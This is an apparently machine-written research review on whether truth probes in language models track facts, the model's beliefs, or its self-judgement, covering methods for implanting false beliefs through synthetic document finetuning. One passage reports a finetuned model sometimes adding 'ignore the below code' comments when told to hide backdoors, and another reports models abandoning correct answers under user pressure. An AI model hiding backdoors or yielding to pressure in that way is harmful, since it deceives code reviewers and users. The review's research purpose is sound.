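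The distinction between a model's own belief and a simulated one also assumes that the model has its own view when nobody has assigned it a role. A defender of the role-play account may deny this, because the helpful assistant is a character too. A stored belief would then have to be whatever stays the same across characters. Some things do seem to stay the same, since Gemma's general facts did so in both conversations and the correct answers remained in the middle layers of Mallen and colleagues' models. A network can also represent two views of the same claim at once. Schouten and colleagues describe a study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang in which linear probes recovered both what the main character of a short story believed and what was true in the story.

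It is therefore too early to conclude that Gemma stopped representing the facts about chakras. The refitted probe had been trained on only one situation in which the expected answer differs from the true one. That situation was opposite day, which reverses every answer, while playing a mystic reverses only a few. Lampinen and colleagues didn't fit a probe on chakra answers given after the conversation and labelled by whether they were true. As with Jayabahu's ally probes, a different direction might still rank Gemma's chakra answers correctly.

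## The model's own judgement and the correct answer

Changing the prompt alone can't show whether a probe reads the facts or the model's stored beliefs, so researchers also need questions that the model gets wrong. Only a probe that reads the beliefs should repeat the model's mistakes on those questions.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) builds a test from such mistakes. It gives each of a model's answers two labels. Objective correctness records whether the answer matches the answer key, and self-judgement records whether the model says "Yes" when then asked "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The table shows the four combinations for the question "What is 14 × 14?"

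| | Model then says "Yes" | Model then says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| It answered 196 | A: right and endorsed | B: right but rejected |
| It answered 197 | C: wrong but endorsed | D: wrong and rejected |

In Lu's example the model answers 197 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86, so the answer belongs in cell C. If it had answered 196 and then said "No", the answer would belong in cell B. A probe for correctness should score B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse. Cells A and D can't distinguish the two probes, because both would score A above D.

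### Two directions from four cells

Each of four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 5,549 maths problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a part in a film, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and had the model judge the two answers in separate conversations. Lu then kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model reads the follow-up question.

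If μ with a subscript is the average activation in a cell, the two directions are

$$W_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct with incorrect answers while holding endorsement fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, which is roughly what an ordinary correctness probe finds when a model endorses most of its correct answers and rejects most of its incorrect ones.

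To see what such a combined probe does with conflict cases, let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Suppose the activation is

$$x = \alpha\, o\, u + \beta\, s\, v$$

where u and v are the directions for correctness and self-judgement. (Lu's version has a further term for the combination of the two, which cancels.) The combined probe then scores C above B, on average, by

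$$4\beta^2 |v|^2 - 4\alpha^2 |u|^2$$

This has the same form as the result for negated statements, where the longer of two components decides the ranking.

Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them, without refitting, on the other subject's conflict cases. As a control, Lu also fitted an ordinary difference-of-means direction using only correctness labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the layers between 40% and 80% of the network's depth.

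| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness | Control, predicting self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
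| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The control's result is the most relevant one for ordinary truth probes. Its training data contained no self-judgement labels, yet in all eight tests it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected.

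The correctness direction failed in the same way. In Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC for correctness on conflict cases was 0.215. The right answers in these cases are exactly the ones the model rejected, so its AUROC for self-judgement was 0.785, and the correctness direction followed the model's judgement as closely as the direction built for self-judgement did. It usually failed even on new questions from its own subject. The one exception was Llama on maths, where it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.693.

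The algebra suggests why. Along the correctness direction, C scores above B by

$$4\alpha\beta\,(u \cdot v) - 4\alpha^2 |u|^2$$

If u and v have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, this is positive once β is more than twice α. The correctness direction can therefore score below chance because it leans towards a stronger self-judgement signal, even if the activations contain information about correctness. Lu found some of this information by comparing answers to the same question across all four cells. The correctness direction gave right answers higher scores, but endorsement had two to four times as much effect. Lu didn't fit a logistic regression on all four cells, which might tilt away from self-judgement, as Jayabahu's mixed probes tilted away from the prescribed answer.

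Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The pattern remained after adjusting for each answer's probability and length, and neither random directions nor directions fitted on shuffled labels reproduced it. It also appeared on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although there the experimenter inserted the answers instead of letting the model choose them. The self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 on these tests, and the correctness direction scored 0.206 to 0.487.

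To check that the signal wasn't just a preference for the word "Yes", Lu had the models reply X for correct and Y for incorrect, then swapped the letters and averaged the two results. The pattern held in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and test, though four of them had only 13 or 4 correct answers that the model had rejected. The directions still came from "Yes" and "No", so only the test labels changed.

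### What the selection builds in

Selecting only conflict cases partly determines the result. Suppose a model computes the net evidence for each answer and outputs "Yes" whenever it is positive, and a probe reads that value perfectly. The probe might predict correctness very well over all answers. But every answer in cell C has positive evidence and every answer in cell B has negative evidence, so on conflict cases even this perfect belief probe has an AUROC of exactly 0 for correctness.

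The correctness direction could have scored well only if the activations encoded knowledge that the model's verdict didn't reflect. The low scores are therefore evidence against this kind of hidden knowledge, at least in a form that a difference of averages can detect. They don't show that probes predict correctness poorly in general, because most answers aren't conflict cases.

The confidence filter matters less. It favours self-judgement because it keeps only strong verdicts, while an answer is always either right or wrong. But when Lu included every verdict, the self-judgement direction still outperformed the correctness direction, each on its own task, in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer test, compared with 252 at the usual cut-off. The restriction to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong could matter more, because the model has no settled answer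 to them. A probe might behave differently on a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

An earlier paper, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, may help explain the self-judgement signal. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) first gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct opinion statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it answer A for support or B for oppose. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt for 134 statements, balanced between the two answers, and found their first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, this component accounted for 26% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.89.

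Lu and colleagues then asked the model whether claims about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong, and computed an axis from the model's activations in the same way. The claims' positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. Because the axis covers both what the model favours and what it agrees is true, they named it the valence-assent axis.

The 0.995 figure overstates how closely the two axes match. The axes themselves correlated at only 0.64, and this correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across eight models. When a task has two possible answers, activations just before the answer tend to fall into two groups, and any axis that separates the groups gives nearly the same scores. The opinion axis's separation of "right" from "wrong" answers therefore doesn't show that goodness and truth are a single representation.

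In seven of the eight models, the axis also followed the model's answers more closely than the facts. In Gemma-2-9B, position along the axis predicted the model's answers about the alphabet with an AUROC of 1.000 and the truth with an AUROC of 0.706. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, where the AUROC was 0.938 for the model's answers and 0.999 for the truth, even though only 78% of its answers were right.

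Adding multiples of the axis to the activations changed more than the model's opinions. It shifted the model's judgements of whether headlines were positive and its choice between "correct" and "incorrect", but not its choice between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's reasoning before it answered. In support of the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, a steered model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it listed their differences when steered towards "No" and their shared classification when steered towards "Yes".

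### Belief, assent or readiness to say "yes"

If the axis represented belief, steering along it should have an effect only when there is a claim to believe. Yet steering still affected the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" after a meaningless row of Xs. Steering against the truth also produced more replies in which the model stated the right facts and then gave an answer that contradicted them. If steering had changed the model's belief, the stated facts should have changed too. The false reasoning about "ice" and "house" fits the belief explanation better, but the model could also have been justifying a verdict it was already inclined to give.

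Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which doesn't ask for a stance. They didn't run this test, but it would be a good one, because someone who came to believe that 3 + 8 is 12 would also give 12 as the sum.

A tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the results either, since the favourable answer was "A" in one task, "M" in another and a high number in a third. But in every task the favourable answer also expressed approval of the item. Separating approval of the item from agreement with the question would require a task that asks whether a claim is false.

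Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tried something similar in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered "YES" on all 1,200 trials, although half the conclusions didn't follow. When they negated the question, accuracy dropped to 38%. The model said "NO" only 40 times, 32 of them for conclusions that didn't follow, where "YES" was now correct. So the model had a strong tendency to say "YES" and a weaker tendency to reject conclusions that didn't follow, whatever the question was. The weaker tendency seems to reflect whether the model assents to the claim itself, though 40 answers from one small model are weak evidence.

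### When a probe shows more than the answer

The same experiment shows how a probe can seem to uncover a hidden belief. A probe on the 0.6B model's activations, tested on forms of argument left out of its training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's answers didn't separate them at all. *Inside-Out* (2025) had reported a similar gap for factual questions. Its probes gave higher knowledge scores than any output-based measure in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, by an average of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

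Villuri and colleagues looked for the lost information in the model's output scores. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. They subtracted one from the other:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO})$$

This margin was positive on every trial, so the model always said "YES", but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. They lowered the margins until about half were negative, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the trials stayed broadly similar. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

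Most of the "hidden" verdict was therefore already in the output, and the model's constant "YES" was a poor indicator of what it judged valid. A similar bias may partly explain why Qwen2.5-72B's activations ranked claims about the alphabet much better than its answers did.

It also affects how to read self-judgement labels. A margin of 2.9 corresponds to a 95% probability of "YES" when the only alternative is "NO", so even a 90% probability of "YES" was relatively unfavourable for the small model. In the film data, Llama rejected two-thirds of its own correct answers, which may reflect a general lean towards "No" more than doubt about each actor. This doesn't overturn Lu's ranking, because an endorsed answer still has a higher probability of "Yes" than a rejected one. But "rejected" may be too strong a word for some of the answers given that label.

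Probes are occasionally right when the model's answer is wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 trials wrong, and a probe trained on other forms of argument gave the right verdict on 63% of them. Unlike Lu's directions, this probe was trained on exact labels from the same task, and its test included answers that the model had nearly got right.

Some of the probe's success in the smallest model did not depend on following an argument. A probe scored 0.962 with the premises present and still scored 0.817 with them deleted, apparently because many false conclusions sounded implausible. Where a false conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, deleting the premises cut the score from 0.915 to 0.592. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did.

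A related problem appears with computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) separately predicted whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. When they applied the program-correctness predictors to a new programming language, the AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 overall but only 0.58 to 0.64 when comparing programs written for the same problem. Much of the predictors' overall performance therefore came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

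They also searched for the part of the activations that determines the verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying six dimensions from one run into another transferred the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet in a new programming language, those six dimensions were no better than random ones at predicting whether the verdict was right, so a state can control a model's verdict on its work while carrying almost no information about whether the model is right.

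### After the user speaks again

If a correctness probe only read the model's judgement of its own answer, the probe's output and that judgement should change together as a conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to separate right from wrong first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and tracked its output through the user's next message. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 questions. When the user only asked it to answer again, it corrected none of its mistakes. When the user supplied the right answer, it corrected 65. When the user said "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative, it corrected 12 mistakes and changed 71 right answers to wrong ones.

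In 81 cases the model was wrong and stayed wrong when asked again. The probe's reading for these answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38, but the probability the model gave when asked whether its answer was true rose by only 0.01. A request to repeat an answer isn't evidence for it, so the probe's reading shouldn't have risen much if it measured either truth or the model's belief. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps.

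Part of the rise is an artefact. A probe's reading starts near 0 for wrong answers to its own training questions, so almost any change in the activations raises it. On questions not used to train the probe, the rise was 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, while in four other models it was negligible, negative or inconsistent. The finding emerged only after the study's two planned hypotheses had failed, so it needs a new test.

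The probe and the model's own judgement diverged further when the user argued for a wrong answer. On held-out questions, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while that of the model's own judgement rose slightly, from 0.852 to 0.862. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the probability it assigned to its current answer being true fell by an average of 0.85, while the probe's reading fell by only about 0.35. When asked, the model judged its new answer false, much as in sycophantic lying.

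The probe may have followed the model's commitment to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar result for stated confidence. Models stated how sure they were of an answer and later chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether they were right.

### Whether a verdict is a belief

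A probe that reproduces the model's mistakes is better evidence of belief than a probe that gets capital cities right. The follow-up question doesn't create the signal. Lu took the activations before that question, and Campos and colleagues found that a probe on the last token of a model's own code predicted whether the code was correct at least as well as a probe applied while the model was judging the code. Some of the mistakes are also stable. Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors in Tran's main test, so the conversation hadn't caused them.

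But self-judgement is still an answer to a question, and the answers are less consistent than beliefs should be. Each of Lu's pairs contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed both in 1,656 of its 2,307 maths pairs (72%), which is like agreeing in one conversation that 14 × 14 is 196 and in another that it is 197. A probe could match those verdicts perfectly and still fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement.

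On the maths questions, the model saw its own working each time and may have found it convincing, so each verdict may have expressed a current belief even though no stored belief supported both. That explanation doesn't work for the film questions, where the answer was only a name and the same model still endorsed both actors in 36% of pairs. "Assent" describes those verdicts better than "belief" does, and a probe that follows them measures how acceptable an answer seems to the model once it has given it.

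## Belief changed while the prompt stays the same

Most of the experiments so far changed the text around a claim, but it is also possible to keep the text fixed and change the model's weights. Suppose further training teaches a model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A probe that tracks stored belief should then give "Cakes bake at 450°F" a higher score than before, while a probe that tracks truth in the world should not, because the claim is still false. However, the retrained model will also answer questions about cakes differently, so the score would also change for a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to give.

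### Writing a false fact into the weights

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to change a model's beliefs using synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They write several paragraphs about a world where a false claim is true and extract the key facts. A language model then proposes kinds of documents that might mention each fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It drafts many documents of each kind and revises them. The researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

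Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and tested how deeply models believe the implanted claims. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tends to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B and sorted them by how much they contradicted the model's prior knowledge.

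| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports the model has read |
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |

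They compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. For narrow editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model associates a subject with a new object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F.

### How well the implanted claims hold up

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the models used the false claims in other tasks. They asked for a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both the prompted and the SDF models usually relied on the claims, though less so for egregious ones, while the edited models mostly didn't.

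When challenged, models trained with SDF mostly kept the implanted claims, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, the model had to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or debate a second model that argued against it. Models told to pretend that a claim was true behaved much like the prompted ones. They did well on direct questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinise their answers, as one would expect if they had accepted the claim without believing it.

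Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens didn't make Qwen3-32B abandon the SDF claims either, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. That could be conviction, but Slocum and colleagues point out that training may never have rewarded models for questioning what they take to be true.

Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but much less well when the model had to reason from the claim. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without learning to reason from it. It would be useful to know whether a truth probe gives different readings for a model that only repeats a claim and one that also reasons from it.

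Egregious claims show most clearly why one behavioural test isn't enough. After Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But it chose the inverse square law when it was shown descriptions of both and asked which was real. They also implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore the below code" comment. The model almost always rejected this claim when it was shown alongside the true version, but sometimes used such comments when a system prompt told it to hide backdoors in its code. A factual belief about reviewers should guide both tasks, so by Van Leeuwen's first test this looks more like acceptance, or just a habit of writing the comment.

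### What truth probes read after the training

Wang and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means probe to Haiku on 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. They then applied it to questions with one correct and one implanted answer, adding each answer in turn. Overall, the probe classified the implanted answers as true and the correct ones as false, and a similar probe gave the same result on Llama. These probes pass the converse test, which a probe that tracked truth in the world would have failed.

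Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with a logistic regression probe fitted on general knowledge. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. SDF usually succeeded, except on the most egregious claims, but prompting usually succeeded too. The probe gave similar readings for a claim the model would defend and one it would soon drop, so stored belief affects the reading, but so do other things.

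The format of the test suggests that the probe may have tracked how acceptable a reply was. It read the last token of the assistant's reply to a multiple-choice question, which was often just the letter of an option. In the probe's training data, the true reply was always the one the question called for. Both SDF and a convincing system prompt can make the false option look like the right reply, so either would flip a probe that tracked acceptability.

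When Slocum and colleagues added the system prompt warning of false training, however, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. A reading that stays high despite a contrary instruction is better evidence of stored belief than a high reading alone.

SDF also makes certain words more likely to occur together. After a model is trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, even a probe that tracked only word associations would score the claim higher. One test would be to train a second model on the same number of documents that mention 450°F only to say that it ruins cakes. The association would still grow stronger, but a probe that reads belief should not score the claim higher.

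### Looking for the old belief

To test whether any trace of disbelief remained, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes on these topics and 20 untouched ones, labelling each statement by whether it was actually true, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. They call these probes adversarial because they are trained to find any direction that still classifies the implanted falsehoods as false.

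For most of the implanted claims, an adversarial probe reads "false". The exceptions were all the claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events before it. An ordinary probe reads "true" for many of the claims that the adversarial probe reads as "false", although the two tests used models of different sizes.

An adversarial probe's ability to catch implanted false claims doesn't necessarily show that the model still represents them as false. When Slocum and colleagues broke such a probe down into sparse features, only some of them concerned false claims. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. The synthetic documents describe their claims as surprising much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly detect that tone. Slocum and colleagues also implanted true facts to stop the probe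 from simply detecting synthetic training, and without those facts it caught more of the false claims.

The claims that probes failed to detect are the best evidence that a model can represent an implanted falsehood in the same way as ordinary knowledge. They are also the easiest cases, because the model's training data contained nothing about the later events, so it had no contrary belief for a probe to find.

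### Training can move the truth direction

A frozen probe can also fail the converse test because training may change how the model encodes truth in general. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probes fitted before and after they trained Llama to play historical characters. The two probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.40 after Open Character Training.

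The choice of probe affected one conclusion. After Open Character Training, both the frozen and the refitted probes gave higher scores to falsehoods that the character believed, but only the refitted probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected. The models' behaviour supported the refitted probe, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

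Training can also change beliefs it wasn't meant to change. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a 3-billion-parameter model, SDF shifted related beliefs in the expected direction but also shifted unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs shifted less, but the change spread less reliably to related ones. We can therefore learn little from a rise in the probe reading for the implanted claim unless the readings for unrelated claims stay steady.

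### A belief that comes and goes with a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact, and then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

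Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief without fitting a truth probe. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation in the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer based on a false fact. These words were prominent in the original model. An SDF model showed them for other false facts but not for the one it had learned. This is close to an ideal converse test, because the sign of disbelief disappeared only where training had changed the belief. However, when a model wouldn't have given the false answer itself, they used an answer written by the tag-trained model, so some of the apparent disbelief could be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

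The tag-trained model showed no more of these words for a false fact in the tag than for a true one. Yet it had never seen the false fact in training, so it had no stored belief in it. Its weights contained a general disposition to rely on whatever the tag said. It also gave up the facts more readily than SDF models did when challenged. The lens therefore seems to read what the model is currently treating as true, which can come from the weights or from the prompt.

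### Measuring belief without a probe

Researchers need a separate measure of belief to test whether a probe reads belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that the lack of good measures is the main problem in this research, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can look up.

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it consistently across several neutral prompts about the same fact. It then tests whether the model contradicts that belief when pressured to say something else. This excludes questions on which the model has no settled answer, such as the film questions where Qwen endorsed two different actors. But neutral prompts can still influence the answers, and a model that leans towards "no" under all of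 them would look consistent.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each reply as a noisy sign of one hidden number, z, the model's degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

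Some prompts told the model to act only if the probability exceeded a threshold τ. Others expressed the same threshold through the costs of mistakes or the terms of a bet. For a threshold of one third, for example, the prompt might say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If L(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] is the log-odds of a probability, their model of these decisions is

$$L\big(\Pr(\text{act})\big) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[L(z) - L(\tau)\big]$$

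Here α is a general lean towards acting and β is how sharply the decision depends on belief. Suppose z = 0.4, α = 0 and β = 3. With a threshold of one third, the odds of acting are (4/3)³, a probability of about 0.70. With a threshold of one half, they are (2/3)³, or about 0.23. The same belief therefore usually leads to acting at the lower threshold and not acting at the higher one.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld outputs correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, and they remained accurate for framings left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. A model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of z, especially in capable models.

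This approach also works for a model that is biased towards "yes" regardless of the question, like the small one in the self-judgement experiments, because the term α absorbs the constant bias and z accounts for the differences between cases.

To check a probe, researchers could estimate z for each patient from the model's decisions, then apply the probe while the model performs another task on the record, such as translating it. A probe that reads belief should rank patients by z even where z is wrong about who is ill. This would test current belief, since the patient's details are in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so the activations would have to come from a comparable point in its reasoning.

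So far, direct comparisons have found only a modest link between probe scores and behaviour. In Sturgeon and colleagues' models, the probe's score for a character's false belief had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether the model would defend that belief when a user objected. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

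### Does the model use the truth direction?

A probe could agree with every behavioural measure and still read something the model never uses. To test whether models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added a multiple of it to the activations over the end of a statement and recorded the models' responses. Adding the direction made the models more likely to call false statements true, and subtracting it made them more likely to call true statements false. Directions fitted on one subject, such as cities, also shifted their responses to statements about Spanish words.

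The experiment used the same kind of prompt as the earlier patching experiment, so the model was again labelling a statement TRUE or FALSE. The result shows that the model uses the direction, or something closely tied to it, to choose a label, but not that it relies on the same direction when it writes code, gives advice or plans a journey.

Ying and colleagues' general direction and Jayabahu's mixed direction both worked better as probes than as ways to change a model's answers. The model may still use the truth information these probes read, because the best direction for reading truth may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries, (t + n, n), where t is +1 for true and −1 for false statements and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers t exactly, so the best probe is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ, on average,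 only in the first entry, so pushing along (1, −1) also changes an entry that has nothing to do with truth.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models. They compared a range of directions between the difference of means Δμ and one that adjusts for how much activations vary within each class:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

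Here Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to Δμ. They adjusted each push to cause the same disturbance on neutral text, so that no direction could steer better just by changing the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than those that worked best for probing. In a sweep across layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A test of whether the model uses a direction should therefore try steering with the difference of means, Δμ, as well as with the best probe.

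Sadeghi and Becker measured truthfulness by the probabilities the models assigned to true and false answers to questions, which goes a little beyond labelling. But answering a factual question is still a task in which truth determines the right reply, and they derived their directions from answers to the same kind of question.

To test whether a model uses a truth direction across tasks, an experimenter could choose one claim and one direction in advance. For example, if a prompt mentions that the bridge into town is closed, the experimenter could push the activations over that sentence towards "false" and then ask for a route, a delivery estimate or a program that schedules buses, without asking whether anything is true. If the model uses the direction as a representation of belief, it should start to treat the bridge as open in all three tasks. Its French translation of the sentence and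 its claims about other bridges should stay the same. A push of equal size along a direction for agreement or approval should not have the same effects.

That would still test only a claim stated in the prompt. To test a stored belief, an experimenter would have to intervene where the model retrieves the fact. A model trained on the false baking documents would be suitable, because a program it writes to control an oven should use 450°F even if the prompt doesn't mention a temperature. If pushing along the truth direction as the model retrieves the temperature restored 350°F in the program, in a recipe and in an estimate of energy costs, that would be good evidence that the direction carries a belief the model uses. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

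## Controls that separate belief from stance

Most experiments on truth probes change one thing at a time, and their results are hard to combine because they use different models, layers, tokens and labels. Poulis and colleagues asked for verdicts but never for false ones, while Jayabahu asked for false answers but mainly about a bit that the prompt supplied. A better experiment would give one model the same statements under every kind of instruction. Most of the pieces already exist, and one person with a good graphics card could run it.

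### The crossed design

The experiment needs about 400 short statements that the model judges correctly under several neutral prompts. Astronomy and medicine are good subjects because people once held many false beliefs about both. The statements should be divided equally among all eight combinations of true or false, with or without "not", and astronomy or medicine, so that neither the subject nor the negation predicts whether a statement is true. Each statement appears under five kinds of instruction.

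| Instruction | Example | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Truth evaluation | "Is the following sentence correct?" | "Yes" if the statement is true |
| Passive reading | "Read the following sentence." | A letter that the prompt names at random |
| Unrelated judgement | "Is the following sentence about medicine?" | "Yes" or "no", whether or not the statement is true |
| Answering falsely | "Is the following sentence correct? Always give the wrong answer." | "No" if the statement is true |
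| Persona | "You are a medieval physician. Is the following sentence correct?" | Whatever the character believes |

For the persona condition, half the statements should contradict what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues have published at least 100 questions for each of two characters, a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. A reader could turn these questions into statements. The prompts describe each character without listing its beliefs, so the model has to supply them.

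Each prompt gives the instruction, then the statement, then a code for the answer, such as "Reply K for yes or R for no. Answer:". The letters change on every trial, as in Jayabahu's game, and every prompt ends with the same token. The experimenter reads the probe at the statement's full stop and at the end of the prompt. At the full stop, the model hasn't seen the code, so the reading can't depend on the letter. Comparing the two positions shows whether an instruction changes how the model processes the statement or only how it prepares its answer.

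Each instruction needs about ten wordings. The experimenter fits the main probe on truth evaluation prompts about astronomy, freezes it, and scores it on the medical statements under all five instructions. She then refits a probe under each instruction for comparison. She should hold out some further truth evaluation wordings that ask whether the sentence is *incorrect*, to test whether the probe tracks the verdict or just the word "yes". She should also record the model's answers, so that when the model gives an answer other than the prescribed one, she can check which of the two the probe tracks.

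### What the controls borrow from psychology

The unrelated judgement control asks the model a question that truth doesn't help answer, such as whether a sentence is about medicine. The idea comes from research on task switching, where people apply different rules to the same digits. If the probe still ranks true statements above false ones, its ranking doesn't depend on a request to judge truth. Nobody seems to have tried this with a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues came closest when they used "Read the following sentence" and a string of meaningless words as prompts, but neither gave the model a competing question to answer.

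Following Orne's idea of quasi-controls, an experimenter could run the instructions without the statements, putting a row of dashes where each statement would be, and compare the probe's readings across instructions. Any difference would come from the instruction alone. Jayabahu ran a related check on probes that distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. The probes still distinguished them when the inserted reply stated no value, so a high score on this task doesn't by itself show that a probe detects lies.

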